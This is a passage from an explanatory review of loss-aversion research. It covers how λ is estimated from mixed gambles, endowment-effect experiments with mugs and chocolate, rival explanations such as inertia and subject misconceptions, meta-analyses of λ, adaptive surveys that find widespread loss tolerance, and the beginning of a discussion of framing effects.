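Different gambles can produce different estimates of λ even when people choose in the same way. For example, noisy choosers might treat gains and losses alike and judge all amounts by proportion, so that going from $6 to $12 matters as much as going from $12 to $24. In Walasek and Stewart's first experiment, the wide range ran from $12 to $40 and the narrow one from $6 to $20. Both cover the same proportional distance, but the wide range spreads it over $28 instead of $14. When gains have the wide range and losses the narrow one, each extra dollar of gain therefore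 seems to matter half as much as each extra dollar of loss, and a model with linear value gives a λ of about 2. With the ranges swapped, it gives about 0.5 for the same choosers.

People who judge by proportion and people who judge by rank could therefore produce the same pattern of λs, but they would differ on the shared gambles. Someone who judges by proportion should treat an even chance of winning or losing $16 the same way in every group, while someone who judges by rank should tend to refuse it after seeing large gains and small losses, and to accept it after seeing the reverse.

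In their reply, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart conceded that comparing λ across different gambles had been a mistake. But they showed that the groups accepted the shared gambles at very different rates, in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. A fixed value function cannot explain this difference, even if the researcher has modelled it wrongly. A theory in which λ depends only on the gamble's own outcomes cannot explain it either, because the shared gambles had the same outcomes for everyone. *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) proposes one such theory, in which λ grows as a gamble's outcomes spread apart.

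The acceptance rates still don't show that the ranges changed loss aversion, because the ranges could have changed a general bias toward refusing instead. André and de Langhe checked how quickly refusals of the shared gambles increased as the stakes rose, and found no difference between the groups. A change in λ should have altered that rate, so the result points to bias. But the evidence is thin. In the first two experiments the ranges had only three amounts in common ($12, $16 and $20), which makes nine shared gambles, and in the third they had only one amount in common. Estimates from so few gambles could easily miss a difference in λ.

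Walasek, Mullett and Stewart argued that estimating λ from risky choices is futile in general. Using a large existing set of choices, they estimated each person's λ from a random half of the gambles and again from the other half. A person's rank in one half did not predict their rank in the other. Random variation in answers accounted for only part of this. They attribute the rest to people's departures from prospect theory, which distort λ differently in each set of gambles. This is a strong reason to doubt individual scores from this kind of model fitting. It applies less directly to the chained-indifference method, which doesn't involve fitting a formula to a random mix of gambles.

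André and de Langhe were not persuaded. In a rejoinder, *How (Not) to Test Theory With Data*, they asked for results that only decision by sampling predicts, attention to results that contradict it, and a new experiment to replace the flawed one. They are right that unreliable estimates of λ can't support a claim about where loss aversion comes from. But the change in acceptance rates doesn't depend on those estimates, and any account of why people refuse mixed gambles has to explain that change.

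## Testing loss aversion by buying, selling and exchanging goods

Loss aversion should also affect choices that involve no gamble. Selling a mug means losing it and buying one means gaining it, so if losses weigh more than gains, people should ask more to give up a good than they would pay to get it. The economist Richard Thaler named this the endowment effect in 1980. Because the outcomes of these trades are certain, researchers can use them to test for loss aversion without making assumptions about decision weights.

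### Mugs and tokens

*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1990) reports the best-known tests. In one, the experimenters gave every second student in a class of 44 at Cornell a coffee mug that sold for $6 in the campus bookstore. Owners marked whether they would sell at each price on a list, and the other students marked whether they would buy at each price, using their own money. In each of four rounds, the experimenters found the price at which supply met demand. They carried out the trades from one round, chosen at random.

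Students received mugs based on where they sat, which is unrelated to how much they like mugs, so about half of the 22 mugs should have gone to students who valued them less than the typical student did. Those owners should have sold to the half of the students without mugs who valued them more, producing about 11 trades per round. The four rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner asked for $5.25, while the median buyer offered $2.75 in the first round and $2.25 after that.

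People might ask high prices and make low offers out of bargaining habit, or because the forms confuse them. To check this, the experimenters had first run the same kind of market with tokens that holders could redeem for a stated sum. The sum varied from student to student, so some trades could benefit both buyer and seller. The three token markets produced 12, 11 and 10 trades, with 11 expected in each.

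Some readers of an early draft still suspected that students misstated their prices to move the market price. So in another experiment, with 59 people, the experimenters drew the price at random from a list ranging from $0 to $9.50. Under this procedure, called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, people do best by stating their true price. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to its owner. If she asks for $6 and the draw is $5.50, she keeps a mug that she would rather have sold. If she asks for $4 and the draw is $4.50, she sells it for less than it is worth to her. The median selling price was $5.75 and the median buying price was $2.25. Only six trades took place, compared with an expected 14.5.

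### Why a third group matters

Buyers and sellers differ in wealth as well as in their reference point. The seller has just received a free mug, while the buyer has to pay with their own money. Franciosi and colleagues (1996) objected that this difference makes the result of the random-price experiment harder to interpret.

Kahneman and colleagues dealt with it by adding a group of choosers. A chooser owns no mug and decides, at each price on the list, whether to receive a mug or that amount of money. Sellers and choosers therefore face the same outcomes, since both go home with either a mug or cash. Wealth can't explain a difference between them, and neither can a shortage of money to spend. But a seller who takes the cash gives up a mug, while a chooser who takes it only fails to gain one. These were the median values in two experiments:

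| | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 students, Simon Fraser University | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| 117 students, University of British Columbia | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

The usual model of the endowment effect, which Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023) set out in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, turns these prices into a λ. Let a mug be worth m dollars to somebody as a gain, and let the value of money be linear. Then

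chooser's price = m,

seller's price = λm,

buyer's price = m/λ.

The buyer's equation assumes that handing over money feels like a loss. Dividing the sellers' median by the choosers' gives a λ of 2.28 in one experiment and 2.00 in the other. Dividing the choosers' median by the buyers' should give the same values if people are equally loss averse about mugs and money, but it gives 1.09 and 1.75.

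Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people are reluctant to sell but not very reluctant to buy. The Simon Fraser prices support this conclusion much better than the British Columbia prices. Whether payments feel like losses affects how to interpret every estimate that uses only buyers and sellers, because the ratio of selling price to buying price is λ if they don't and λ² if they do.

### Swapping a mug for chocolate

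An exchange experiment needs no prices. Knetsch gave every student in one class a mug for filling in a questionnaire, then offered to swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate. Students in another class received the chocolate first and could swap it for a mug. Students in a third class chose between the two, and 56% took the mug.

Without an endowment effect, the other two classes should have ended up with the same split, with 44% of the mug owners and 56% of the chocolate owners trading. Only 11% of the mug owners and 10% of the chocolate owners traded. The two predicted rates add up to 100% whatever people's tastes are, so half of all participants should trade when the groups are of equal size.

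Knetsch assigned whole classes to a condition instead of individuals, but differences in taste between the classes are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A bigger limitation is that the trading rate doesn't measure the size of λ. A mug owner with loss aversion swaps only if the chocolate is worth more than λ times the mug. If most students barely cared which they had, a λ of 1.05 could have stopped nearly all of them from trading.

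A normal trading rate would also be hard to interpret. *Heterogeneity of Gain-Loss Attitudes* cites a review of eight studies in which about 22% of people were gain-loving, meaning they gave gains more weight than losses. Such people should be eager to swap, and their trades can hide other people's reluctance to do so.

### Explanations that don't need loss aversion

Inferring loss aversion from these experiments requires assuming that ownership shifts the reference point and changes nothing else that matters. Critics have found several other things that ownership might change.

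Bargaining habits are one possible explanation for why people ask more to sell a mug than they would pay to buy one. The token markets are evidence against this explanation, but each token's value was printed on the form, so students didn't have to work it out. Students who are unsure what a mug is worth may fall back on the habit of asking high. Kahneman and colleagues themselves thought that loss aversion is irrelevant to tokens, because people simply compare two sums of money. The token markets therefore rule out confusion over the forms better than they rule out habits that depend on an uncertain value.

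Owners may also value a mug by what it would sell for, and buyers by how much use they would get out of it. If a mug is worth $3 to each of them and shops charge $7, the owner could ask for $7 and the buyer could offer $3 even if neither minds losses more than gains. The $5.25 that Cornell students asked for a $6 mug fits this explanation well. The results for pens fit it less well, because the pens had a visible price tag of $3.98 and the median owner asked for only $1.75 to $2.50.

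An offer can also be evidence of what a good is worth. In *Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, an online discussion, a reader imagines owning a trading card that seems to be worth about $5. If a stranger offers $5 for it, the card may be worth more than the owner thought, and if a stranger offers to sell one for $5, it may be worth less. A sensible trader might therefore ask for $6 when selling and offer $4 when buying. A price drawn at random is not evidence of a good's value, but people may still set their prices this way out of habit from ordinary life.

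### Training and anonymity

The random-price procedure, also called the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, encourages people to state their true valuations only if they understand it, and many may not. *Failure of the Becker-Degroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects* (Bull, Courty and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the procedure fails with people who are new to it.

In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), Plott and Zeiler combined the precautions that earlier experimenters had used separately. They kept decisions anonymous, used a random-price procedure, trained participants in how it worked and gave them paid practice. With these controls, the gap between selling and buying prices for mugs disappeared. It returned when they used the 1990 procedures instead. They concluded that the gap reflects misunderstanding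 of the task, and that researchers should not treat it as evidence of loss aversion.

In 14 practice rounds, Plott and Zeiler had people price lottery tickets, four of which paid a certain sum. Their article did not analyze those rounds, but Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) did and found a large and persistent gap between buying and selling prices. They then repeated the experiment and again found a gap for lotteries but not for mugs.

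In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied that the lotteries were only a training tool, and admitted that their abstract should have said so. They also thought the lottery prices were unusable because many people had stated irrational values, and because sellers and buyers seemed to hold different beliefs about how the same lottery would turn out.

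That defense preserves the mug result but weakens the general explanation. If people understood the pricing procedure well enough to price a mug consistently, misunderstanding it can't be why they priced lotteries inconsistently. Plott and Zeiler have to attribute the inconsistent lottery prices to a separate confusion about chance.

It is also unclear which of the precautions removed the gap for mugs. One reader in the online discussion notes that one of the three experiments had no practice before the mugs and gave much the same result. Another points out that, under the new procedures, buyers also held a mug before deciding whether to pay to keep it. Kahneman and colleagues noticed in informal pilots that the endowment effect was more consistent when people physically received the good. If holding a mug is enough to make it feel owned, Plott and Zeiler may have given both groups the same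 reference point, and loss aversion would then also predict no gap.

*The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap* (Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler, 2015) reports a failed replication of the result. The gap for mugs evidently depends on procedure, but nobody has shown that the procedures reduce it by removing confusion.

### Inertia

David Gal ran a mug experiment as a graduate student in 2003 and found the usual gap between selling and buying prices. He told Undark he was struck that "people just didn't really care very much" about the mugs. He began to suspect that owners kept theirs because they had no particular reason to do anything else.

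Gal and Rucker (2018) generalized this argument in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*. In an exchange experiment, keeping the mug both avoids a loss and requires no action, as does refusing a gamble. They conclude that the evidence does not show that losses, on balance, have more impact than gains, and that which matters more depends on context.

*The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) describes an experiment in which Gal asked people to imagine owning a quarter minted in one city and being offered a quarter minted in another. People preferred to keep the coin they had, even though they would lose nothing by swapping. But in other research that Gal reported, people did trade identical goods when they were paid a nickel to do so.

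If a nickel is enough to overcome inertia, inertia alone can't explain why sellers of mugs ask three or four dollars more than buyers offer. Gal attributes the gap to people having only a vague idea of what a mug is worth. Suppose someone feels sure that a mug is worth at least $3 and at most $7. They would clearly prefer the mug to any amount below $3, and would clearly prefer any amount above $7 to the mug. In between, they have no firm preference, so they do nothing. They therefore won't sell a mug for less than $7 or pay more than $3 for one.

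This implies that if people have to act to keep a good as well as to get one, both prices should come from the bottom of the range. Gal and Rucker tested this by asking some people what they would pay to have their phone repaired and others what they would pay to get a repaired phone. They asked similar questions about driving to fetch a forgotten notebook or a new one, and about keeping or acquiring fiber-optic internet. They found little difference between keeping and getting a good, although participants said they saw keeping it as avoiding a loss.

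All of those choices were hypothetical. Collins is more impressed by an experiment in which Gal and Rucker gave people either a pen or a chocolate bar. When offered a swap, people tended to keep what they had, as in Knetsch's classes. But when they had to actively choose between the two, about the same share took the pen whichever item they had started with.

A defender of loss aversion can reply that the new question changed the reference point, so that people stopped thinking of the pen as theirs. Collins calls this kind of reply one of the least satisfactory features of prospect theory, since anybody can invent a shift of reference point after seeing the result. The 1990 price lists offer a better objection to the inertia explanation. Sellers had to mark either "sell" or "keep" at every price, so they couldn't keep the mug by leaving a row blank, and they still asked for more than twice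 as much as choosers. This doesn't rule out inertia, because an owner who marks "keep" is still choosing to leave things as they are. Comparing sellers with choosers rules out differences in wealth, but it can't separate inertia from loss aversion. Choosers have no mug to keep, so both explanations predict that they will name a lower price than sellers.

In one of two replies published with Gal and Rucker's article, Itamar Simonson and Ran Kivetz agreed that the endowment effect has plausible explanations other than loss aversion, such as the awkwardness of haggling over something trivial. But they found the questions about keeping a good too artificial to be strong evidence. They also thought Gal and Rucker had underplayed the better evidence that people routinely refuse an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. In their view, loss aversion exists on average, and researchers should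 ask what makes it larger or smaller.

Higgins and Liberman (2018) conceded more in *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points*. They defended the idea that people are especially sensitive to changes near a reference point, but not the idea that people must be more sensitive to losses than to gains. For example, just missing a train feels worse than missing it by an hour, and just catching one is more satisfying than arriving early. People may also have several reference points at once. Staying where they are can feel like a loss to someone focused on progress and a gain to someone focused on security.

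The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both replies accept that experiments with mugs and chocolate are weak evidence for a general law, and the remaining disagreement is largely about gambles.

### Does a person have one λ?

If the endowment effect and the refusal of mixed gambles both come from loss aversion, people with a stronger endowment effect should also refuse more mixed gambles. Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann tested this in a 2022 paper. Their participants were the 360 German-speaking car buyers who had also answered the price list of €6 coin tosses.

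Each person stated both a selling price and a buying price for a toy car before learning from a sealed envelope which role they had. The selling price averaged €5.50 and the buying price €3.24. In a separate group of 300, who each stated only one price, the averages were €5.79 and €2.89, so answering both questions seems to have had little effect on the prices. Gächter and colleagues divided each person's selling price by their buying price and used the result as their λ for goods. The median was 1.73, and 82% of people had a ratio above 1. For the coin tosses, the median λ was 1.33.

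The two measures ranked people's loss aversion similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.68 among the 281 people who gave usable answers to both. People who accepted every coin toss had an average price ratio of 1.05, which is almost no endowment effect. Gächter and colleagues argue that confusion about prices could hardly produce this pattern, since the coin tosses involved no pricing.

They also report that loss aversion was stronger for goods than for gambles, but this difference depends on whether people feel the payment as a loss. If they do, the price ratio is λ², and the median λ for the toy car is √1.73, or 1.32, which is almost exactly the figure for the coin tosses.

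The correlation is the strongest evidence that one trait underlies both effects, but general caution or inertia would also produce a positive correlation. A person who tends to answer "no" will look loss averse on all three lists, because refusing to sell raises the selling price, refusing to buy lowers the buying price, and refusing to bet raises λ for gambles.

Chapman, Dean and colleagues looked for the same link in four surveys totaling 4,000 American adults and found almost none. They measured selling and buying prices for lottery tickets, so that both effects concerned money, and used three measures of loss aversion in gambles. The endowment effect appeared in every sample, but people with a large gap between their two prices were no more loss averse in gambles than anyone else.

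Chapman and colleagues found that the price people would ask for a ticket was unrelated, or weakly negatively related, to the price they would pay for it. Noise is a poor explanation for this, because the researchers corrected for measurement error and both prices predicted other measures of people's attitudes to risk, with correlations of up to 0.66. Selling prices correlated with one cluster of those measures and buying prices with another.

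The use of toy cars in one study and lottery tickets in another may not explain their different results. Chapman and colleagues cite a 2022 study of the German population by Fehr and Kübler, which used an exchange task to detect the endowment effect and also found no relation to loss aversion in hypothetical gambles. The kind of participant may matter more. An earlier study by Dean and Ortoleva found a positive correlation among students at a selective university, and Chapman and colleagues partly reproduced it with students in Pittsburgh. In their national samples, they found only noisy hints of it, among people in the top 5 to 10% on an intelligence test. Intelligence doesn't obviously explain the result for German car buyers, who were not selected for it.

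Chapman and colleagues think that theories which separate the two effects fit their data best. In one such theory, cautious utility, people are unsure how much a ticket is worth to them and are cautious, so they sell only at the top of the plausible range and buy only at the bottom. This is close to Gal's account of vague preferences. Caution can also make people avoid gambles that mix gains and losses if they are unsure how to weigh one against the other, but a person may have either kind of uncertainty without the other. On this theory, the ratio of selling to buying prices measures how uncertain a person is about the good's value and is not an estimate of λ.

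## Why estimates of loss aversion differ between studies and populations

Tversky and Kahneman's λ of 2.25 came from 25 graduate students, but financial simulations still use it as the typical value. Researchers have since published hundreds of other estimates, and several groups have pooled them. Brown and colleagues collected coefficients reported in any field between 1992 and 2017. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's 2018 meta-analysis used the raw choices from experiments with mixed gambles. In 2014, Neumann and Böckenholt pooled studies of how shoppers choose between brands, where a price above the shopper's reference price counts as a loss and a price below it as a gain.

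| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | 607 reported coefficients from 150 papers | 1.955 (95% interval 1.820 to 2.102) |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 19 sets of choices from 17 articles, all fitted with one formula | 1.31 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | 109 estimates from 33 studies of brand choice | 1.49, or 1.73 after adjusting for differences between studies |

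The gap between the highest and lowest averages is large. If value is linear, someone with a λ of 1.31 will risk $10 on a coin toss to win anything over $13.10, while someone with a λ of 1.955 would need to win more than $19.55.

### What went into each average

Brown and colleagues included estimates from laboratory gambles, stock prices, television game shows and transport surveys. They left out papers that measured buying and selling prices without using them to estimate λ. Replications of Kahneman and Tversky's choices among gains alone, or among losses alone, test other parts of prospect theory. They can't be used to estimate λ, however many countries they cover, because λ cancels out of those choices.

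Walasek, Mullett and Stewart could include only 17 articles because they needed the original data. They fitted the same formula to every data set, with equal exponents for gains and losses, so their results don't depend on each research team's preferred model. Only six of the 19 data sets showed reliable loss aversion on their own.

The choice of formula probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 1.31 and 1.955, because Brown and colleagues found no reliable difference in λ between papers that used different utility formulas. A better test would compare the published coefficient with the refitted one for each of the 17 articles. If they matched, the low average would have to come from the selection of available articles. Refitting also can't change which gambles people saw, and Walasek and Stewart showed that changing the range of amounts alone can move the median λ from above 1 to below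 it.

Neumann and Böckenholt found less loss aversion in brand-choice studies that allowed for differences in shoppers' tastes. A likely reason is that price-conscious shoppers, who react strongly to any price, buy cheap brands and get used to low prices, so most other prices look like losses to them. An analyst who treats all shoppers alike will see strong reactions to losses and may mistake price-consciousness for loss aversion.

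### Means, medians and missing standard errors

λ can't fall below zero, but it has no upper limit, so a few extremely loss-averse people can raise a group's mean far above its median. Brown and colleagues found 85 cases in which a paper reported both figures for the same people. The mean was higher in 80 of them. On average, the means were 3.47 and the medians 1.71, although both summarized the same choices.

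The pooled loss aversion coefficient is 2.40 for means of individual coefficients, 1.73 for medians, and 1.84 for coefficients fitted to a whole group at once. For a typical participant, 1.73 is therefore a better guide than the overall estimate of 1.955.

A meta-analysis also has to decide how far to trust each estimate. In the simplest model that Brown and colleagues used, an estimate moves toward the overall mean by the fraction

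se² / (se² + τ²),

where se is its standard error, a measure of its imprecision, and τ measures how much the true values vary. In their data the overall mean was 1.81 and τ was 0.75. A reported λ of 4 with a standard error of 0.2 barely moves, to 3.85. With a standard error of 1, it drops to 2.59.

Of the 607 estimates, 192 had no standard error. Brown and colleagues calculated four from p-values and approximated 64 from the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the individual coefficients. They imputed the other 124, relying mostly on the tendency of larger coefficients to have larger standard errors.

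The paper's appendix approximates the standard deviation by multiplying the interquartile range by 1.35, but for a normal distribution one should divide by 1.35. If the calculations followed the printed formula, those 64 standard errors are about 1.8 times too large, and the estimates received too little weight. However, these estimates make up only a tenth of the data, and the imputed errors mattered little, since the average was 1.962 without them.

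The structure of the model made more difference. The simplest version, which treats all 607 estimates as independent even though 53 came from one paper, gives an average λ of 1.81. Grouping the estimates by paper and allowing for the skewed distribution of λ raised the average to 2.05. Reducing the influence of outliers then lowered it to 1.955, and all three averages are well above 1.31.

### Have low estimates gone unpublished?

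If journals prefer papers that find loss aversion, the average published estimate will be too high. Brown and colleagues found that λ was about 0.25 lower in unpublished papers, but the 95% interval ran from 0.67 lower to 0.15 higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

They also plotted each estimate against its standard error. Without publication bias, imprecise estimates should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. Instead, many were far above it and few were far below. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but so would the fact that estimates can't fall below zero, which leaves more room for error above the average than below it.

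A more worrying possibility is that the true λ is around 0.8 to 1 and journals have filtered out most of the low estimates. In a 2021 working paper, Brown and colleagues rejected this explanation because the lopsided pattern appeared only among estimates whose papers had reported a standard error, and they saw no reason for journals to be biased only toward those papers. That argument is weak because they had imputed most of the other standard errors themselves, and a plot of imputed errors is poor evidence of what journals accept.

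*Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) cites a review by Yechiam and Hochman that suggests much less loss aversion. Of 24 studies that offered people an even chance of winning or losing the same amount, only four reported loss-averse choices. This count doesn't measure λ, and small studies can miss a modest effect. But if most people had a λ near 2, most should refuse such a bet, and even a small study would usually detect that.

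### What the next study might find

The interval from 1.820 to 2.102 shows the uncertainty in Brown and colleagues' estimate of the average λ across papers. Individual papers vary more widely, and in the preferred model their averages have a standard deviation of about 0.74. Under the skewed distribution that Brown and colleagues assumed, about 95% of papers should have an average λ between 0.9 and 3.8. A new study could therefore find no loss aversion, or a λ of 3, without contradicting the meta-analysis.

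Brown and colleagues attributed less than 1% of this variation to sampling error, so larger samples would not remove much of it. They attributed the rest to real differences between and within papers. The features they recorded, such as type of participant, reward and method, explained only about 14% of the variation between estimates in the 2021 version.

Average λ differed widely between the healthy volunteers in two medical studies. In *Increased Loss Aversion in Unmedicated Patients with Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, it was 1.13 for 34 healthy volunteers and reliably higher, at 1.57, for the unmedicated patients. In *Heterogeneity of Loss Aversion in Pathological Gambling*, 26 healthy volunteers had an average of 4.73 and a median of 3.74, both far above the average for the patients in the first study. A patient group's λ is therefore informative only when compared with that of a comparison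 group that answered the same questions.

### A questionnaire that adapts to each person

Many experiments can't detect people who give losses less weight than gains. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, by Chapman and colleagues, calls such people loss tolerant (λ below 1). It cites the example of the general-population survey whose median λ depended so much on the formula. None of that survey's 56 lotteries had a negative expected value. If value is linear, people with λs of 0.5 and 0.9 would both accept every favorable mixed gamble, so distinguishing between them would require unfavorable ones.

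Chapman and colleagues used their adaptive program, which chooses each question based on earlier answers. At the start, it treats all values of λ between 0.1 and 4.5 as equally likely, along with a wide range of curvatures for the value function. After each answer, it shifts probability toward the values that fit the answer. A person who accepts a slightly unfavorable gamble may next see a worse one, which a fixed questionnaire might never offer.

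In the main version, participants answer 20 questions, each a choice between a sure amount and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. Some lotteries have only gains, some have only losses, and some mix the two. The program starts with an average λ of 2.3, which represents substantial loss aversion, so a person's estimate falls below 1 only if their choices provide evidence for it.

The polling company YouGov gave this questionnaire to a representative sample of 1,000 American adults in early 2020. It had given a ten-question version to another 2,000 in 2015 and surveyed them again about six months later. People played for points that they could exchange for money or gift cards, and received a stock of points before any section in which they could lose some. For comparison, Chapman and colleagues put nearly the same questions to 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh in 2021 and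 369 in 2019. They also used two kinds of price list in the 2020 survey and with the 2021 students. The table shows the share of people who were loss tolerant:

| Method | General population | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 20 adaptive questions (2020; students 2021) | 57% | 32% |
| 10 adaptive questions (2020; students 2021) | 47% | 22% |
| 10 adaptive questions (2015; students 2019) | 55% | 16% |
| Price list that varies the possible loss | 54% | 35% |
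| Price list that varies a sure amount | 42% | 23% |

About half the general population was loss tolerant by most of these measures. In the 20-question version, a third of people had a λ below 0.57 and another third had one above 1.23. A λ of 2, which many textbooks treat as typical, would therefore be high for an American adult.

The result doesn't depend much on the program. In one question, everybody could accept or reject an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. Accepting implies a λ below 1 if gains and losses have the same exponent and decision weight. Sixty percent of the general population accepted the gamble, compared with 28% of students.

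The 87 economists surveyed predicted, on average, 31% for students, which was nearly right, and 30% for the general population, which was half the true figure. Only 10% of the economists said they would take the gamble themselves. Economists who rely on their own reactions, or on experiments with students, may therefore overestimate how widespread loss aversion is.

### Did the free points make people bold?

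People may mind losing points less if they have just received them as a gift. Chapman and colleagues respond that their participants were not generally inclined to take risks, since only 39% preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a sure $5.90, although the lottery averaged $7.50. They also tested a model in which people count the gift as part of their winnings, so that no outcome is a loss. It predicted 59% of the answers to the 20 questions, compared with 74% for the model with a reference point of zero.

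These checks don't fully answer the objection, because a person could be cautious about gains and still find it easier to lose a gift than their own money, which would lower the measured λ. But the students also received free points, and most were loss averse. The gift may have lowered λ in both groups, but it can't easily explain why the groups differed.

Careless answering is not a good explanation either. Among the 90% of people who passed all three attention checks, 53% were loss tolerant.

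The findings still conflict with the survey by Mrkva and colleagues, in which only about 5% of American households would accept an even chance of winning or losing $20. Those bets were imaginary and came in a price list, while YouGov's panel members played for points with real value. The surveys differ in too many ways to show which difference produced the gap. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning members of one national sample to real or imaginary stakes and to different sets of gambles.

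### Students, age and ability

Cognitive ability was the strongest predictor of λ among the personal characteristics that Chapman and colleagues examined. They measured cognitive ability with nine questions, including visual puzzles and arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer. Its correlation with λ was 0.20, so it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in λ between people.

High scorers accepted fewer unfavorable mixed gambles than low scorers did (35% compared with 60%), but they also accepted fewer favorable ones (65% compared with 74%). This means they weren't simply better at picking the option with the higher average payoff.

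Age and education help explain the gap between students and everyone else. Among people in the national sample who were under 35 and had a college education, 31% were loss tolerant, almost the same share as among the students. This group included only 138 people, but they took the same survey as the rest of the national sample, which suggests that the gap comes from who the students are rather than from when they were surveyed or how they received their money.

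The meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues shows no such gap. If anything, λ was 0.17 higher in studies of the general population than in studies of university students, though the 95% interval ran from −0.14 to 0.48. Chapman and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because both groups answered nearly the same questions, while the studies in the meta-analysis used different gambles and procedures. The link with ability is less certain, since Chapman and colleagues cite one large American study that also found it and a large Danish study that did not.

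Loss aversion shows no clear pattern with age. Gupta and Mukherjee (2025), in *Age-Related Differences in Loss Aversion*, pooled five data sets covering 1,120 people aged 15 to 93 and found that loss aversion was lowest at about 51. With so few data sets, differences between the studies could look like differences between ages. Chapman and colleagues found no reliable relation with age in their 20-question version, and slightly less loss aversion among older people in the shorter version.

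A person's λ is moderately stable. In the 2015 sample, estimates made about six months apart had a correlation of 0.38, similar to the 0.41 for risk aversion. Of the people who were loss tolerant in the first survey, 71% were loss tolerant again in the second, compared with the roughly 55% expected if the two surveys were unrelated. The questionnaire therefore measures something lasting, but a single score is a poor predictor of one person's choices six months later.

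The scores also correlate weakly with people's behavior and circumstances outside the survey. Loss-tolerant people had gambled more recently, had fewer assets, kept more of their financial assets in stocks and reported more financial shocks, such as losing a job. The correlations with gambling and financial shocks were about 0.12 in magnitude. Chapman and colleagues can't tell whether loss tolerance leads people into losses or repeated losses make further ones easier to bear.

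### The procedure also changes the other parameters

λ depends on the exponents and decision weights that a researcher puts into the formula, and these also vary with the method. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers. They covered every parameter of prospect theory except λ. The average exponent was 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, which means that the value function bends more than the traditional 0.88 implies.

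The way people were asked was the most important predictor of the results. Some studies have people make separate choices between two options, while others use a price list in which a gamble stays the same and a sure amount rises from row to row. After adjusting for other features of the studies, Imai and colleagues found that the exponent was about 0.25 higher with price lists. The exponent in turn affects the estimate of λ. Suppose two people are each indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10, and gains and losses have equal exponents and weights. If separate choices give one person an exponent of 0.67 and a price list gives the other 0.92, their λ values are 2^0.67 = 1.59 and 2^0.92 = 1.89, even though both have the same attitude to the mixed gamble.

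Other differences between the studies might explain part of the 0.25 gap. But Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Bouchouicha and colleagues that presented identical choices in both formats, and its results suggest that the format itself changes people's answers. If so, the answers violate procedure invariance, the assumption that a preference should not depend on how researchers measure it. Prospect theory makes this assumption and does not explain the violation.

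Decision weights are less of a problem for coin tosses, at least on average. In the weighting formula that Imai and colleagues use as their baseline, the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ),

where γ describes how sensitive a person is to changes in probability, and δ raises or lowers all the weights. When p is one half, γ cancels out and the weight is δ/(1 + δ). The average δ was 0.98 for both gains and losses, which gives a weight of 0.495 in each case. The usual assumption of equal weights is therefore reasonable for an average study.

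The assumption that gains and losses have equal weights can fail in a particular study, because values of δ for gains and losses were almost unrelated (r = 0.10 across 109 pairs). A quarter of the reported values were below 0.83 and a quarter above 1.23. A study with a δ of 1.23 for gains and 0.83 for losses would have weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and assuming equal weights would make its λ about 18% too low.

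### What a study needs to report

Readers can't compare two loss aversion coefficients without knowing which gambles produced them. A paper should list every gain, loss and probability, describe the order and layout of the gambles, and say whether any possible loss was larger than the gain. It should also say whether people risked their own money, money they had been given, or hypothetical money.

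A study that estimates λ should report how it defines λ, the exponents, the decision weights and any bias toward refusing. If the exponents for gains and losses differ, it should also report the unit of money, because the value of λ depends on it. Researchers who prefer an unusual formula can also report a second λ from a common formula, with equal exponents and weights for gains and losses, so that others can compare it with earlier work.

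The paper also needs to report the median, the share of people with a λ below 1, a standard error, and the number of people excluded for inconsistent answers. Averages and standard errors are easier to interpret for the logarithm of λ, which puts 0.5 and 2 at the same distance from 1. Publishing the raw choices lets others refit everything. Researchers can also compare populations without a formula by using a simple acceptance rate, such as the 60% who would risk $12 to win $10.

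## Whether the results show a preference, a mistake or a reasonable reading

People often cite the disease problem as proof that human choice is irrational. That argument has three premises: the two versions describe the same options, readers understand this, and a rational person's preferences depend on the options, not their wording. If all three are true, anyone who would choose the sure program under one wording and the gamble under the other is making a mistake. Kühberger rejects this conclusion and takes framing effects as a sign that the processes of human judgment are adaptive. Whether he is right depends on the kind of frame.

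### When a frame carries information

The two versions of the disease problem are equivalent only to readers who take the numbers as exact and work out the outcomes left unstated. Not everyone does, but DeKay and Dou matched the descriptions and still found a framing effect, so these gaps in the wording can't explain all of it.

In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie pointed out that even complete descriptions with exact numbers can convey different information. Speakers choose a description for a reason, and a listener who can guess the reason learns something that isn't in the numbers.

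One of their experiments used two glasses, one full of water and one empty. Participants poured half the water from the full glass into the empty one. The experimenter then asked for either the "half-empty" glass or the "half-full" one. Both descriptions fit both glasses, but people who heard "half-empty" were more likely to pick the glass that had started full. Calling a glass half empty suggests that it used to hold more.

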